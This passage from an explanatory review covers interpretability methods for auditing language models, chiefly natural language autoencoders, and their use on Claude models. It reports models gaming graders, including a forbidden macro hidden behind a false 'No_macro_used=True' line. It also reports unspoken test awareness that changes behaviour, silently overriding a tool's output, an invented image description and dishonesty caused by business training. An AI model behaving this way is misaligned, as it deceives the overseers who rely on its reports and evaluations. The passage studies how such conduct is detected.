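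They then repeated the oracle and logit-lens audits on 19 of the *Lottery* models. The logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original, as measured by how much general knowledge they had kept (a correlation of 0.76), how well they conversed (0.61) and how naturally they reasoned (0.58).

The two studies' results may conflict because they use different notions of realism. The *Lottery* varies how the behaviour got into the model, while the re-audit measures how normal the finished model is. A badly damaged model may simply produce noisier readouts. The 19 models also cover three quirks, which could explain part of the correlation.

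The result was similar in a second group of 80 models, however. Each followed a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car, and the researchers retrained them all with DPO. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. In a third group, with planted biases about patients' gender, age or race, an investigator agent's success was also correlated with the measures of realism.

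An auditor therefore can't reduce a method's benchmark score by a standard amount to estimate how well it would do on an ordinary model. They can instead look at what the methods have found in ordinary models, such as the copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of using internal methods on its own Claude models.

### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the main new tool in these audits. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.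 Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

An SAE has the same aim but is limited to the latents in its dictionary, while the verbaliser can write anything. Unlike an activation oracle, the verbaliser also doesn't need anyone to choose a question.

Training has two stages. First, another Claude model summarises short pieces of text, and the verbaliser and reconstructor learn to convert between these summaries and the activations for the same text. Without this stage, the verbaliser produces nonsense. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns to predict the real activation from each description. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from becoming unreadable.

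Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error were 0.3, the score would be 0.7. The first stage reaches 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6–0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two models could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

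Invented details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text never cited. Its claims about general themes were true more often than its claims about specifics, and claims it repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those it made once. But these checks only cover claims about the input text, because there is no original to compare with claims about what the model is representing internally.

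### A score on the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model from Anthropic's blind auditing game, whose hidden objective was to please reward models. The teams that succeeded in the original game could search the model's training data. In the new test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the objective without that data, and the autoencoder's training text also lacked the documents about reward models.

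Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools. This improvement answers the worry that internal tools only help an auditor search the training data, although agents with the autoencoder still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

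To succeed, an agent had to show the model had learned that its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Typically, the agent provoked one of these habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, then found a description linking the habit to reward-model bias. The autoencoder mainly helped explain the odd habits, since it did not significantly increase the number that agents found.

The result also depended on the choice of layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer often referred to particular habits but never to the reward models behind them. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a latent for reward-model bias there. An auditor investigating a new model wouldn't have that guidance.

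### What the autoencoder found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model switched to it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

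This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the answers untranslated, which would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples.

This is the best-supported finding from the audit, because the faulty data exists whether or not the descriptions are accurate. But the model's answers revealed the behaviour, and the autoencoder only suggested its cause. Even suggesting the cause may not have required looking inside the model, since Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess such causes from a description of the behaviour.

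In the second case, too, automated behavioural tests came first. They showed that the model sometimes ignored the results of software tools. In one example, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the effects of SAE latents on the output, also indicated that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

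The third case concerns what a model represents about its own grading. During training, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros (a kind of programming shortcut). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions at that point referred to misleading a grader, though the model never mentioned this in its written text.

To study this kind of grader awareness under controlled conditions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt stating that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description of one activation, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions:

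$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

The edit made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did. It didn't mention odd numbers, so this is good causal evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

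Anthropic's own researchers did the checks in all three cases. The company has released the code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method. However, they can't repeat the work on Claude's activations or search its training data.

### Does the model register that it is being tested?

In the first two cases, the odd behaviour was visible in the model's answers. Unspoken test awareness is harder to detect, because a model may represent a scenario as a test without mentioning this. Such awareness matters for every evaluation, since a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

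Some Claude models openly speculate that they are in a test, a tendency that peaked with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic already knew about this behaviour, so it had reason to look for an unspoken form of it.

The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, the model showed test awareness in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive coding, although it never mentioned being in a test in those transcripts. It also showed test awareness on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic puts the figure for ordinary user conversations at less than 1%.

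Nobody can check these figures directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried three things that should change a model's test awareness:

- **Using real transcripts instead of evaluations.** Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' coding sessions, only two counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering the model towards or away from test awareness.** The measured rate rose or fell as expected.
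- **Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic.** The rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were within the range of chance.

Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that the measure tracks test awareness, but its percentages aren't reliable. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected test awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

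A model may also represent that it is being tested without behaving differently. Some of the descriptions counted as test-aware mainly identified the format of a well-known benchmark, which a model could recognise and still answer normally. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether test awareness changes what the model does.

Anthropic researchers built three directions for an earlier version of Opus 4.8 from pairs of prompts, including one that contrasted an AI "undergoing testing" with one having an ordinary conversation. They suppressed each direction while the model worked through 200 simulated scenarios. The model mentioned being in a test less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Deception, cooperation with misuse and leaving out important information increased most, while behaviours such as seeking power remained rare.

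Part of this effect may come from damage to the model. Suppressing unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less. One of these control directions reduced mentions of tests about as much as the real ones did. Suppressing any of the three real directions also made the model's output somewhat worse. The experiment suggests that detecting a test makes Opus 4.8 behave somewhat better, but it doesn't reliably show how much. The researchers also chose the concept and built the directions from labelled prompts, so this was not an unsupervised search.

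The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 4.8 could distinguish the institute's evaluations from real use. When asked, the model did so reliably, with 79% accuracy even when the evaluations were synthetic copies of real tasks. This shows that the model can recognise tests, but not that it does so without being asked.

### Watching a model during training

Anthropic also searched for problems while Opus 4.8 was still in training. Its researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, cheating and distress, and found SAE latents corresponding to them. They sampled transcripts from training and flagged any where one of these latents was more active than on 99% of a reference set. Claude grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

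The distress latents led to "answer thrashing", in which a model repeatedly switches between candidate answers. In an example from Opus 4.6, the model kept writing 48 even though its own calculations kept giving 24. The list of concepts to search for did not include this behaviour, so a search that starts from chosen concepts can still lead to something more specific. This was a rediscovery, because Anthropic had already described it in Opus 4.6.

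The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, giving an investigator agent transcripts that already looked suspicious. In one, the user asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there, and the model invented a description. Its written reasoning didn't mention the problem, but a latent for missing attachments was active. The invention was visible from the transcript alone, but the latent was evidence that the model had detected the missing image, so the answer was probably more than an ordinary mistake.

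The most worrying trend in Opus 4.8's training was its growing tendency to reason about graders. Anthropic found it by using Claude to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose.

The researchers then used a natural language autoencoder to look for the same thing where the model didn't write it down. They sampled 50 tokens from each of tens of thousands of episodes. In about 5% of episodes, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned one. A second check flagged the model as adapting its work to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading.

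With so many tokens, a small error rate could produce a large share of the 5%. Suppose one reference is enough to count an episode, and the descriptions wrongly mention a grader at one token in 1,000. If these errors are independent, the share of episodes with at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The true error rate may well be lower. The similar measure of test awareness flagged less than 1% of ordinary user conversations, which implies an error rate below about one token in 5,000. But errors may be more common on training tasks, which resemble graded exercises much more than those conversations do. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates either, and calls the evidence preliminary.

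It is also unclear whether this grader awareness affects what the model does. Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its own success than earlier models, the opposite of what one would expect from a model optimising mainly for appearances. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic asked to review a draft of the assessment, pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. So far, the autoencoder has found a difference in the model's representations that has no known effect on its behaviour.

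### The side effect in Claude Opus 4.7

The business-skills training of Claude Opus 4.7 is the reverse case, because it clearly changed the model's behaviour but no internal method was reported to have helped find the change. Anthropic had trained the model to do business and to resist other AI agents that tried to exploit it. This training also contributed to unintended misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty.

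In its short account of the case, Anthropic writes that it monitors and investigates how different kinds of training affect alignment, and that it "discovered" the side effect. It doesn't credit an autoencoder or any other internal method, or say when it made the discovery. Ye and colleagues, who cite this account, place the discovery after the model's release. Anthropic was already using internal methods at the time, and had measured test awareness in Opus 4.7 with the same three directions it later used for Opus 4.8.

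Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. The effects appeared in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct that recent models had shown, but Opus 4.8 was also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

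The comparison supports Anthropic's diagnosis, although the two models also differ in other ways. A developer could isolate the effect of the business data by training two versions of a model that differ only in that data. Comparing their activations would be a fair test of model diffing on a side effect that nobody planted.
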